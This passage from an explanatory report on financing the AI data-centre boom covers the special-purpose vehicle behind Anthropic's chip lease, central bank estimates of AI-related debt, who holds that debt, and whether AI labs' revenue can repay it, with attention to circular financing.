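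The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom produces in partnership with Google. Broadcom sells the chips, so it had a direct interest in the deal. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises Broadcom on $35 Billion Capital Solution with Apollo and Blackstone* (2026) describes the wider programme, AI XPV Platform, as Broadcom's own, with Apollo and Blackstone as its first anchor investors. The programme is meant to finance over 20 gigawatts for leading AI labs through 2028, so the Anthropic deal may be the first of many.

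An Apollo unit called Atlas SP Partners set up the special-purpose vehicle. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic first commits to leasing racks of TPUs from the vehicle for five years. The vehicle then borrows from investors to buy the racks, and uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

The vehicle sold three kinds of notes, which add up to $34.5 billion. Quartz (2026) gives the terms:

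| Notes | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes, according to The Paypers. So banks did lend directly to a vehicle of this kind, although they took the safest part of the debt.

The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's backing is worth. If the A2 notes had paid the same 8.5% as the B notes, they would have cost the vehicle another $660 million a year. Broadcom's backing explains only part of that difference, because senior noteholders are repaid before junior ones and would accept a lower rate anyway. Chicago Booth's analysis describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips.

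Published accounts differ about what Broadcom promised. According to Chicago Booth, Broadcom will make up the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. The Paypers, summarising the Financial Times, mentions only interest payments that Anthropic misses. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from Cape Fear Advisors, puts Broadcom's exposure at $29 billion. That figure fits the first version better, because covering a few years of interest would cost much less.

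With a guarantee on that scale, Broadcom risks more in a slump than the lost sales other chipmakers face. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could owe noteholders billions of dollars just as it lost a major customer. Chicago Booth makes this criticism and compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of 2008, whose guarantees were weakest when investors needed them. The problem is real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Those insurers had guaranteed many times their own capital and had no other business of any size. Broadcom has a large software business as well as chips, so having to pay out on $30 billion of guarantees would hurt it badly but wouldn't necessarily ruin it.

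Broadcom disclosed in an April filing, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic’s continued commercial success".

Broadcom backed 87% of the debt in the deal, which mostly supports Van Nieuwerburgh's view in March that AI labs could not borrow on this scale alone. Epoch AI points out that some investors were willing to rely directly on Anthropic and its chips for the other 13%. Those investors required a high return of 8.5%.

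The notes stay off Anthropic's books, as Chicago Booth's analysis says, but under US rules a five-year lease would still create a liability once Anthropic received the equipment. That liability should be large, because chips lose value quickly and the lenders need five years of rent to repay most of what they lent. Hyperion's lenders can wait for later renewals or a guarantee payment, so Anthropic would record a much larger liability, relative to the debt, than Meta does. Anthropic had not published its accounts when Cape Fear Advisors wrote, so outsiders could not check this.

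### Chip-backed loans and securitisation

Neoclouds also borrow against chips, but they usually don't try to keep the debt off their own balance sheets. A neocloud typically sets up a subsidiary that buys the chips, signs a contract with a customer, and pledges the chips and the contract to a lender. Because the neocloud controls the subsidiary, it has to include the subsidiary's debt on its own balance sheet. The customer, often a hyperscaler or an AI lab, gets computing capacity without recording the loan. Chicago Booth estimates that such specialist providers have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

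If the borrower defaults, the lender takes the chips and sells them. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this to aircraft leasing, an established business in which lenders rely on the resale value of the planes, but adds that AI chips have shorter lives and are far more likely to become obsolete. Nobody yet knows what used chips will sell for in a weak market. Suppliers sometimes step in to reassure lenders. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data centre capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave fails to sell through early 2032. The deal protects CoreWeave's lenders in roughly the way that Meta's guarantee protects Hyperion's.

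Securitisation usually comes later, once a data centre is open and has tenants. The owner transfers the rents from one or more sites to a vehicle, which sells bonds and pays the bondholders from the rents. It pays senior bondholders first, and junior bondholders take the first losses in return for higher interest. The owner gets its money back early and can use it to build again. Chicago Booth estimates that infrastructure and asset-backed securities of this general kind total roughly $60 billion.

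### Do the structures share risk or hide it?

One argument for these structures is that they fund long-lived assets with long-term money. A data centre's shell and power supply last for decades, and life insurers and pension funds want investments that pay out over decades to cover the annuities and pensions they owe. The tenant pays for the building while it uses it. Lenders cannot suddenly demand their money back, as bank depositors can.

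The structures also attract investors who would otherwise lend less or nothing, and they spread ownership more widely. They give the hyperscaler some flexibility too. Meta says that Hyperion provides "strategic optionality" as AI markets develop. If Meta wants to leave after four years and other companies' demand for data centres is very strong, it will owe nothing further.

Sharing risk is the weakest of these arguments, at least for Meta's ventures. Meta's guarantees exceed the debt, so the lenders mainly bear the risk that Meta itself can't pay, as they would if they had bought its bonds. The outside owners take some risk, and so do the lenders if the guarantee's conditions aren't met or it expires before the debt is repaid. But Meta keeps most of the risk that the campus will lose its value in the first 16 years. The extra $5 billion or more of interest on Hyperion therefore buys Meta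 some flexibility and less debt on its balance sheet, but little protection against that risk. The Anthropic deal transfers more of the risk, to Broadcom and, for the B notes, to investors who have no guarantee.

The main argument against these structures is that they allow more borrowing than a hyperscaler's own accounts suggest. Outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power supply, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt on those assets is often 70–80% of their cost, in line with ordinary property and project lending. Debt is a smaller share of the whole build-out, about 40% in a Morgan Stanley projection he cites, because the hyperscalers use much of their equity to buy chips. Meta's ventures borrow an even larger share of their costs. In El Paso, debt equals 89% of the development cost, although some of it may pay for interest and fees during construction. Lenders can accept so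 little equity because the guarantee protects them against losses, as equity normally does.

In the September version of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk" and can make it harder to observe. How much harder depends on the company. Meta discloses its guarantees, its uncommenced leases and its maximum loss on Hyperion, so a careful lender can add them to Meta's recorded debt without waiting for new disclosure rules. This is much harder for a private company such as Anthropic, or for a vehicle whose accounts only its lenders see.

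But disclosure doesn't reduce the obligations. Including the one for El Paso, Meta's two guarantees initially total about $41 billion, and a slump in demand for data centres would make payments on both more likely at the same time.

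## How much AI debt is there, and who holds it?

Estimates of AI debt published in 2026 range from about $200 billion to more than $4 trillion, mostly because they measure different things. Some count only the bonds issued in one year, while others count all outstanding debt. Some exclude private loans, and the largest include future rent and purchases. The abstracts of the two October bulletins give no totals. The most useful figures come from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB), which all reviewed threats to financial stability in November.

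### The main estimates

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November has the widest range of figures. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing" by October, about five times the 2023 figure of $130 billion. The Fed also added up the obligations of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

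The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026 and estimates their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a market estimate of $599 billion for this year's AI-related debt issuance but does not say who made it. The oldest figure in the table is from January, when Aldasoro and colleagues estimated private credit's outstanding loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion.

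| Estimate by | Date | Borrowers | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | January 2026 | AI-related companies, broadly defined | Private credit loans outstanding | over $200bn |
| Bank of England | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | Bonds expected in 2026 | over $305bn |
| Unnamed market source | 2026 | AI-related borrowers | Debt issued in 2026 | $599bn |
| Federal Reserve | October 2026 | Advanced-computing borrowers | Debt issued in 2026, without some private deals | over $680bn |
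| Federal Reserve | October 2026 | Advanced-computing borrowers | Publicly traded debt outstanding | over $1.1tn |
| Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | Seven technology companies | Debt on their balance sheets | over $800bn |
| Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | Seven technology companies | Leases that have not begun | over $1tn |
| Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | Seven technology companies | Guarantees and contract commitments | over $2tn |
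| Bank of England | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | just over $4tn |

Adding these rows together would count many of the same obligations two or three times.

### New debt and outstanding debt

Issuance is the amount of debt that borrowers sell over a period, usually a year. Outstanding debt is everything they still owe at a given moment. If a company sells a $10 billion bond to repay an old one of the same size, issuance rises by $10 billion but outstanding debt doesn't change.

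The Fed's two totals imply that as much as three fifths of the $1.1 trillion outstanding is less than a year old, if borrowers have repaid little of the debt they sold in 2026. Few of these loans have been through a downturn, or even reached the point where the data centre is open and has to cover its costs. A low default rate so far is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

The seven companies' $800 billion of recorded debt is smaller than the $1.1 trillion, even though it includes debt unrelated to AI. Broadcom, for instance, borrowed heavily to buy the software company VMware in 2023. The $1.1 trillion covers many more borrowers, such as data centre developers and special-purpose vehicles, but only debt that paid for advanced computing. Identifying that debt takes some judgement, because hyperscalers often sell bonds for "general corporate purposes" and an analyst has to decide whether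 to count the whole bond, part of it or none.

Differences of this kind, or a different cut-off date, could explain why one estimate of issuance is $599 billion and another $680 billion. Borrowers were selling nearly $70 billion of AI debt a month in 2026, so the gap amounts to only about five weeks of borrowing.

Estimates of the hyperscalers' own bond sales also vary. EconoTimes gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies in 2026, and the whole range is below the Bank of England's figure. The Bank was forecasting the full year, and some of the lower estimates may cover only part of it. Even the lowest estimate is nearly double the $121 billion the hyperscalers issued in 2025.

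### Is AI 8%, 10% or 31% of the bond market?

According to the Bank of England, the hyperscalers' $305 billion is about 8% of the investment-grade debt that borrowers worldwide will issue in 2026. In October the International Monetary Fund put AI's share of issuance at about 10%. The Fed's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Fan 2026, *Major Federal Reserve report: AI pushes up stock valuations*).

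The Fed's 31% is compatible with the Bank of England's 8%, and is higher mainly because it is a share of a smaller market. The Bank of England's figure implies a global market of roughly $3.8 trillion. The Fed looked only at investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, presumably in the US market. This excludes banks, which are among the largest bond issuers. The Fed also counted all AI-related borrowers with good ratings, while the Bank of England's percentage covers only the hyperscalers. EconoTimes puts investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion for the year. If that is 31% of the Fed's market, the market is about $1.2 trillion, less than a third of the global one.

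The relevant share depends on the investor. For a pension fund that buys bonds worldwide, hyperscalers have made up about a twelfth of the new supply. For a fund limited to American industrial and technology companies, AI borrowers have made up almost a third, so avoiding them would have meant avoiding a large part of the market. That fund's total holdings will have changed more slowly, because most of its bonds were issued in earlier years.

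The Bank of England also found that AI-related debt issuance, once chipmakers and data centre operators were included, was larger than that of many governments, including the United Kingdom's.

### Public and private debt

In the Fed's report, "public debt" means debt that trades on public markets, rather than its usual meaning of government debt. Data companies record the size, price and interest rate of these bonds, so they are fairly easy to count.

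Private deals are harder to count. The Kansas City Fed included securities that companies sold under Rule 144A, which lets them sell to large institutions without registering the offering with the US regulator. The institutions can trade these securities among themselves, so many of the sales show up in market data. The Kansas City Fed left out directly negotiated placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law. Life insurers have long been the main buyers of those placements.

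Two financing vehicles with nearly identical data centres could borrow the same amount on similar terms, and only one would appear in the Fed's $680 billion figure. According to EconoTimes, neither the $680 billion nor the $599 billion should be treated as a subset of the other. The Fed warned that private deals make total AI debt difficult to measure.

The $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt and January's $200 billion of private credit give a rough total of $1.3 trillion. That total is probably too low, because it omits ordinary bank loans and uses an old figure for private credit. However, the January figure also included some companies that build no AI data centres. A reasonable guess seems to be that borrowers owed between $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion in late 2026, but nobody has the data to check it.

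### Commitments of $3 trillion or $4 trillion

The larger figures include promises as well as loans. The Fed found that the seven companies it studied had over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds these two amounts together and notes that they have grown faster than the companies' debt. Adding the $800 billion of recorded debt brings the total to at least $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's figure of $4 trillion.

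The Fed's and the Bank of England's figures are similar partly by chance. The Fed included Nvidia and Broadcom, which make chips and are not normally counted as hyperscalers. The Bank of England included backup facilities, under which a company agrees to provide money if another source falls through. Still, both central banks found, using different methods, that the largest technology companies have promised several times as much as they have borrowed.

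These lease commitments are less burdensome than the same amount of debt because the Fed's figure is undiscounted, meaning it includes rent due years from now at full value. At an interest rate of 5%, twenty equal yearly payments are worth today about 62% of their total. Over $1 trillion of undiscounted rent might therefore add $600 billion to $700 billion to balance sheets once the leases begin, depending on how long they run.

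The companies also get something for most of this money. Leases give them the use of data centres, and purchase commitments give them chips or electricity. If demand for AI is strong, they will want all of it and would have had to pay for it anyway. But a company pays out on a guarantee only when something has gone wrong, and it may get nothing useful in return. The $2 trillion is hard to interpret because it combines guarantees, which companies may never have to pay, with purchase orders, which they normally pay in full.

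Some money is also counted more than once. When a vehicle borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it, the vehicle's notes count as AI debt and the hyperscaler's rent counts towards its commitments, although the rent will repay the notes. Similarly, if one of the Fed's seven companies promises to buy chips from another, the promise adds to the total even though the group owes outsiders nothing more.

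### Why exposure is not expected loss

Exposure is the most that a company or lender could have to pay or lose under its contracts. Expected loss is usually much smaller. Banks calculate it by multiplying the exposure by the chance that the borrower defaults and by the share they would lose if it did. If a bank has lent $100 billion to borrowers with a 2% chance of default in the coming year, and would lose 40% of each defaulted loan, its expected loss is $0.8 billion.

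The Bank of England's $4 trillion is an estimate of what the hyperscalers might have to pay, not what their lenders might lose, so applying such a formula to it would be a mistake. The estimate covers obligations that could create exposure and, as EconoTimes points out, is not a total of losses already recognised.

Exposures can also overlap, so adding them up can count the same loss twice. At Meta's Hyperion campus, lenders have $26 billion of exposure and Meta has a maximum loss of nearly $46 billion, for a total of about $72 billion on a $27 billion campus. But much of Meta's loss would consist of payments to the lenders, so a fall in the campus's value would not cause both to lose their full amounts unless Meta could not pay.

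Expected loss also has a weakness: it is an average, so it doesn't show whether defaults would happen together. Ordinary defaults happen at different times and for different reasons, so a lender with many borrowers can plan for a steady rate of losses. AI borrowers all depend on demand for computing, so they could do well for years, with losses far below the average, and then default together. The size of the exposure therefore still matters to central banks, even if the expected loss is small.

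### Banks

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of who holds AI debt. Bonds trade every day, many private lenders disclose little, and investors often lend to data centres through other investors. The Fed lists the main holders and has a figure for the banks it supervises.

According to EconoTimes, the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the large technology companies, data centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing the build-out. Much of this is presumably loans and credit lines rather than holdings of the $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt. Some of the lending to a company the size of Microsoft or to an electricity supplier would exist without AI.

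The banks' exposure overlaps with other lenders' exposure. If a bank lends $1 billion to a private credit fund, which lends it on to a data centre, the same billion counts as both bank exposure and a private credit loan. The bank is better protected than the fund because the fund's investors lose money first. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers large banks' exposures.

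### Bond funds, pension funds and insurers

Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt that the Fed counted. This is consistent with the estimate of $368 billion of investment-grade AI bonds, a little over half of the $680 billion. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers are the usual buyers of such bonds, so they probably own the largest share of AI debt, though the Fed's figures as reported don't show how much each holds. Many savers have lent to the build-out this way without choosing to. A fund that tracks a bond index has to buy more of a company's bonds when the company borrows more.

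They also hold the safest part of the debt. They would lose money through default only if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped paying, which would take far more than a disappointing year for AI. Their bonds could still lose some market value if credit spreads rose. A pension fund that holds a bond to maturity can usually ignore such a fall, but a mutual fund whose investors are withdrawing money may have to sell.

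High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier debt and the equity in related structures, EconoTimes reports, citing the Fed. High-yield funds buy bonds rated below investment grade, and many neoclouds and developers have such ratings. Life insurers hold both safer and riskier debt. They buy hyperscalers' bonds for safety and special-purpose vehicles' notes for extra interest, but both depend on the same few companies.

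### Private credit

The January figure of more than $200 billion is the best available for private credit funds, but it is certainly out of date. Aldasoro and colleagues projected that the funds' AI loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. In June, the financing of Anthropic's chips created $34.5 billion of notes, of which banks bought $6 billion. If private credit funds bought all the rest, that deal alone would add about a seventh to the January total once the financing vehicle has drawn the money. If lending continued at that rate, the total could reach $300 billion years before 2030.

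The funds may not have taken all the rest, because private credit and insurance now overlap. Apollo, which led the deal with Blackstone, owns a large life insurer, Athene. A loan that Apollo arranges can go to a fund whose investors chose to take the risk, or it can back the annuities of retirees who don't know about it. Statistics that classify loans by arranger will therefore overstate the funds' holdings and understate the insurers'.

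Private credit has also lent to software companies that AI may displace. These loans are separate from its lending for data centres and larger, having passed $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to Chicago Booth. They financed software businesses, mostly in buyouts, and counting them with the data-centre loans would more than triple the apparent size of private credit's AI lending. The software loans get more attention partly because many of the lenders publish their portfolios.

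Business development companies are among the lenders that publish figures on their lending. *AI disruption in private credit* found that their $115 billion of software loans made up over 80% of their technology lending, which leaves less than $29 billion for all other technology companies. Unless they classify data centres as property or infrastructure, they have lent little directly to the build-out. They may not be able to lend much more, either. Fan, citing the Fed's review, reports that their prices had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals and more money was leaving than coming in.

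### Guarantors

The holder of a loan doesn't always bear its risk, as with the Anthropic notes that Broadcom backed. The Fed pointed out that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, and that hyperscalers and chip designers own shares in some of the smaller borrowers. In a downturn, large technology companies would therefore bear part of the loss on a neocloud's debt, so their exposure is greater than their balance sheets show.

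Such a guarantee reduces the risk for the neocloud's lenders but adds risk for the large companies' bondholders. Even a bond fund that has avoided neoclouds can have some exposure to them through the guarantor's bonds.

### Holders in the euro area

European investors have lent to American technology companies by buying their euro-denominated bonds. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (2026) put big technology companies' bond sales in EU markets at €40 billion by the start of September. The borrowers include Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to the journalist Federica Meta's *AI, le Big Tech Usa aumentano le emissioni di bond in euro* (2026). Borrowing in a second currency gives them access to more lenders, which helps when their borrowing needs are outgrowing any single market.

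AI companies account for nearly 8% of long-term corporate bonds in euros, according to ECB figures reported in CEO Magazyn Polska's *EBC* (2026). The ECB warned of concentrated risk. The Bank of England's figure is similar only by coincidence, because it covers a year of new bonds of all maturities and currencies. Long-term bonds appeal especially to life insurers and pension funds. If they are also the main buyers of AI companies' long-term bonds, these bonds make up a larger share of their corporate bond holdings than of other investors'.

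Governments and technology companies sell bonds to the same buyers. In a blog post of 31 August, ECB economists warned that the companies' bond sales could reduce demand for government debt and so raise European states' borrowing costs, according to Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe*. The effect is likely to be small on the figures so far, because €40 billion is small compared with what euro area governments borrow every year. It could matter more for the longest bonds, which fewer investors buy.

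The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, concludes that euro area banks are not materially exposed to a fall in AI-related assets, but that some non-bank investors are more vulnerable. It adds that the banks could still suffer through their strong links with non-banks. The largest American banks, by contrast, have close to $1 trillion at stake. This is partly because American banks are the main lenders to American technology companies, and partly because the Fed counted all their links to the sector, while the ECB judged how much a fall in AI assets would hurt.

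## Will AI earn enough to repay the debt?

AI companies now earn roughly enough to pay for the data centres already running, but far too little to pay for those under construction. Their income is growing fast enough that it could cover both within a few years. If it doesn't, the hyperscalers can repay their lenders with income from their other businesses. AI labs and neoclouds mostly can't, and some of them are placing orders with money from their own suppliers.

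### What one gigawatt has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, with $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power infrastructure. How much the campus must earn each year depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful.

Suppose the equipment loses its value evenly over 5 years, the buildings and power infrastructure lose theirs evenly over 20, and investors want 7% a year on the full cost. That rate is about midway between the 5.75% and 8.5% on the main notes that financed Anthropic's chips. In the first year, the equipment would lose $5.6 billion of its value, the buildings and power infrastructure would lose $0.65 billion, and interest would be $2.9 billion. The campus would therefore have to bring in about $9.1 billion, plus enough to cover staff and electricity. Electricity would add only $0.6 billion, because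 a gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, at an assumed price of $70 each.

The first year is the most expensive because the owner hasn't yet repaid any of the cost. A level payment, like that on a mortgage, spreads repayment and interest evenly over the life of each asset. The table shows both measures and the first-year cost per hour for each chip. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is about 421,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

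| Useful life of the chips | First-year cost | Level yearly payment | First-year cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.9bn | $11.9bn | $3.48 |
| 5 years | $9.1bn | $8.1bn | $2.47 |
| 8 years | $7.0bn | $5.9bn | $1.90 |

The hourly figures assume that customers rent every chip for every hour of the year. If they rent the chips for only 70% of those hours, the five-year figure rises from $2.47 to $3.53.

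Shortening the chips' life by two years raises the owner's costs more than extending it by three years lowers them. The owner also benefits a lot if the chips outlast the loan. A campus that had paid off its chips over five years would need only about $1.3 billion in the sixth year for its buildings, its power infrastructure and the interest on them, plus its running costs. It could rent out the old chips cheaply and still make money. But if customers will only pay for new chips by then, the owner would need about another $28 billion to replace them.

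The 7% is probably too low for the weaker companies because the figure counts the owners' money as debt, and owners usually want a higher return than lenders. Each extra percentage point adds $410 million to the first-year cost.

### What the AI labs earn

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of that came from customers who pay by the amount of data its models process, and a smaller part came from subscriptions.

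Together the two labs were earning about $108 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. If they had spent all of it on computing, they could have covered the first-year cost of about 12 gigawatts, almost exactly the amount of hyperscale capacity announced since 2024 that was running by September. The 20.6 gigawatts then under construction would need about $190 billion a year more.

The plans for 2032 would require much more revenue. At the level payment for five-year chips, the 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's September scenario would have to earn about $1.5 trillion a year. The figure is $2.2 trillion with three-year chips and $1.1 trillion with eight-year chips. To reach $1.5 trillion, the labs' revenue would have to double about every 19 months for six years.

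Anthropic has been growing much faster than that. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of the year. But OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months don't establish a trend, but a lender who relied on OpenAI's projections would have overestimated its results for the quarter.

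The labs' revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI earns because it omits the AI services that hyperscalers sell under their own names and whatever AI adds to their advertising income. But adding all cloud revenue would overstate AI's earnings, since much of it is unrelated to AI and some is what the labs pay to rent computing power. Some sales would also be counted twice because Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

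The income AI can eventually produce is harder to estimate. BIS economists reviewed studies in which AI often cut the time a task took by 20% to 50%, which explains why customers are willing to pay for it. Estimates of the gain for whole economies are mostly below 1% a year, because companies adopt the technology slowly and have to reorganise their work around it. Debt due in five years may have to be repaid before those changes are complete.

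### Losses, and who covers them

Lenders to a data centre care less about whether a lab makes a profit than about whether it pays for its computing. According to MarketWatch, Anthropic's computing bill wiped out its third-quarter profit, but such payments repay data centre debt. If a lab earns enough from customers to cover its computing bill but makes no profit, the lenders are still repaid.

By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic are in very different positions. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million. If both losses are for the third quarter, Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its costs and OpenAI's covered less than half. OpenAI had to cover the rest with money from investors or its own savings.

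OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier forecast. OpenAI's landlords get paid as long as investors keep providing the money, but investors can stop at any time, and the landlords' own debts run for years. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), OpenAI has already cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, which is half the cash it expects to use up in 2027.

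The largest loss in the news is the least useful for judging whether AI can repay its debt. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* (The Culled Criterion) attributes most of that loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do its notes, and it may have to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. By the time of the filing, Anthropic's ordinary business was bringing in more cash than it used.

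### Orders that depend on two customers

Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by pointing to their backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but the companies haven't yet earned. Part of that backlog is the AI labs' commitments to buy computing. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone, by Rijo's count.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments all come from the same filing but vary widely, probably because they count different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, The Culled Criterion about $637 billion, and the newsletter writer Michael Parekh about $800 billion. OpenAI's commitments come to $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital.

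| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $16.95bn |
| Quarterly operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.57bn |
| Computing commitments | $750bn | $441bn to about $800bn |

If OpenAI's commitments fall evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it will owe nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. It will have to grow very fast, raise the money from investors, or renegotiate. A supplier may prefer renegotiating to forcing its largest customer into bankruptcy. A supplier's backlog is therefore worth its full value only if its customers grow as much as they expect to.

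For a similar reason, low vacancy in data centres is weak evidence of demand. A landlord counts a site as occupied once a tenant has leased it, even if the tenant has no customers yet. If demand fell, vacancy would rise only when leases ended or tenants stopped paying.

### How circular financing works

A backlog is even weaker evidence when the supplier has funded the customer. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes circular deals in which the supplier does this by buying a stake in an AI lab or neocloud.

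Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing a year from the company for three years. The cloud company shows lenders this $30 billion order and borrows $20 billion to build a data centre. In the first year the lab has no paying customers, so it pays the rent with the $10 billion it received for its shares. The cloud company records that $10 billion as revenue, though the money was originally its own.

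In the second and third years, the lab has to pay from customer revenue. The table excludes interest and running costs and assumes the lab finds no new investors.

| Over the three years | Customers pay the lab $10bn a year | Customers pay the lab $4bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the cloud company records | $30bn | $18bn |
| Part that was its own money | $10bn | $10bn |
| Money from outside | $20bn | $8bn |
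| Debt it has to repay | $20bn | $20bn |
| Shortfall | none | $12bn |
| Its shares in the lab | worth $10bn or more | worthless |

At the end of the first year, the cloud company's accounts show $10 billion of revenue and $20 billion of unfilled orders in both cases, so a lender could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

In the bad case, the cloud company loses $12 billion of rent and a $10 billion investment at the same time. If the customer had been independent, the cloud company would have lost only the rent, and it could have sold its $10 billion of other investments to cover most of the shortfall. Anyone who had lent to the lab would also lose money. A bank that had lent to both companies to spread its risk would find both in trouble for the same reason.

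An order from an independent customer is better evidence of strong demand for AI because that customer could have spent the money on something else. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lender thinks strong and weak demand are equally likely. If an independent lab would place a large order 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak, an order raises the lender's estimate of the chance of strong demand from 50% to 80%. A lab that can get funding only by placing the order might do so 90% of the time when demand is strong and 60% of the time when it is weak, so its order raises the estimate only to 60%.

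The supplier is risking its own money, which should be some evidence that the customer is sound. But it risks less than it appears to if its profit margin is high. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has spent a net $3 billion on shares nominally worth $10 billion. It can therefore take risks on customers that an outside investor would turn down.

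### The IMF's count

The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023. In these deals, companies put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

The equity comes to about a fifth of the promised payments. Even if the funded companies send all of it back to their suppliers, the other four fifths has to come from lenders or paying customers. Calling this funding "circular" therefore exaggerates how much of the money returns to its source. The debt is the greater concern because it brings the total outside money to $950 billion, which could cover about two thirds of the promised payments before AI has earned anything.

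Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that hyperscalers led the equity investments and that the companies that received them owe about $320 billion of the debt. Presumably the investors or special-purpose vehicles owe most of the rest. A handful of the funded companies account for most of the financing and the revenue promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have together made computing commitments similar in size to the IMF's total, so they may well account for much of it.

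The IMF calls the problem "wrong-way risk", because investments in these companies "depreciate in value precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired". Vamvakidis and Wu explain that trouble at an important funded company would lower its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes in it, which would in turn weaken the debt that the deals had built up.

The IMF became more concerned during the year. In April it said that AI investment could slow if the war persisted, hurting companies that relied on circular financing, but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October it named a correction in AI-related markets as one of three risks that could sharply tighten financial conditions.

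### Assets pledged more than once

BIS economists also warned in June that companies poorly disclose the terms of circular deals and data centre leases, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times".

Suppose a neocloud borrows $7 billion against chips worth $10 billion, and an affiliate borrows another $7 billion from a second lender against the same chips. Each lender believes its collateral is worth $3 billion more than its loan. If both borrowers default and the chips sell for $8 billion, the lender with the first claim gets its $7 billion back and the other gets $1 billion.

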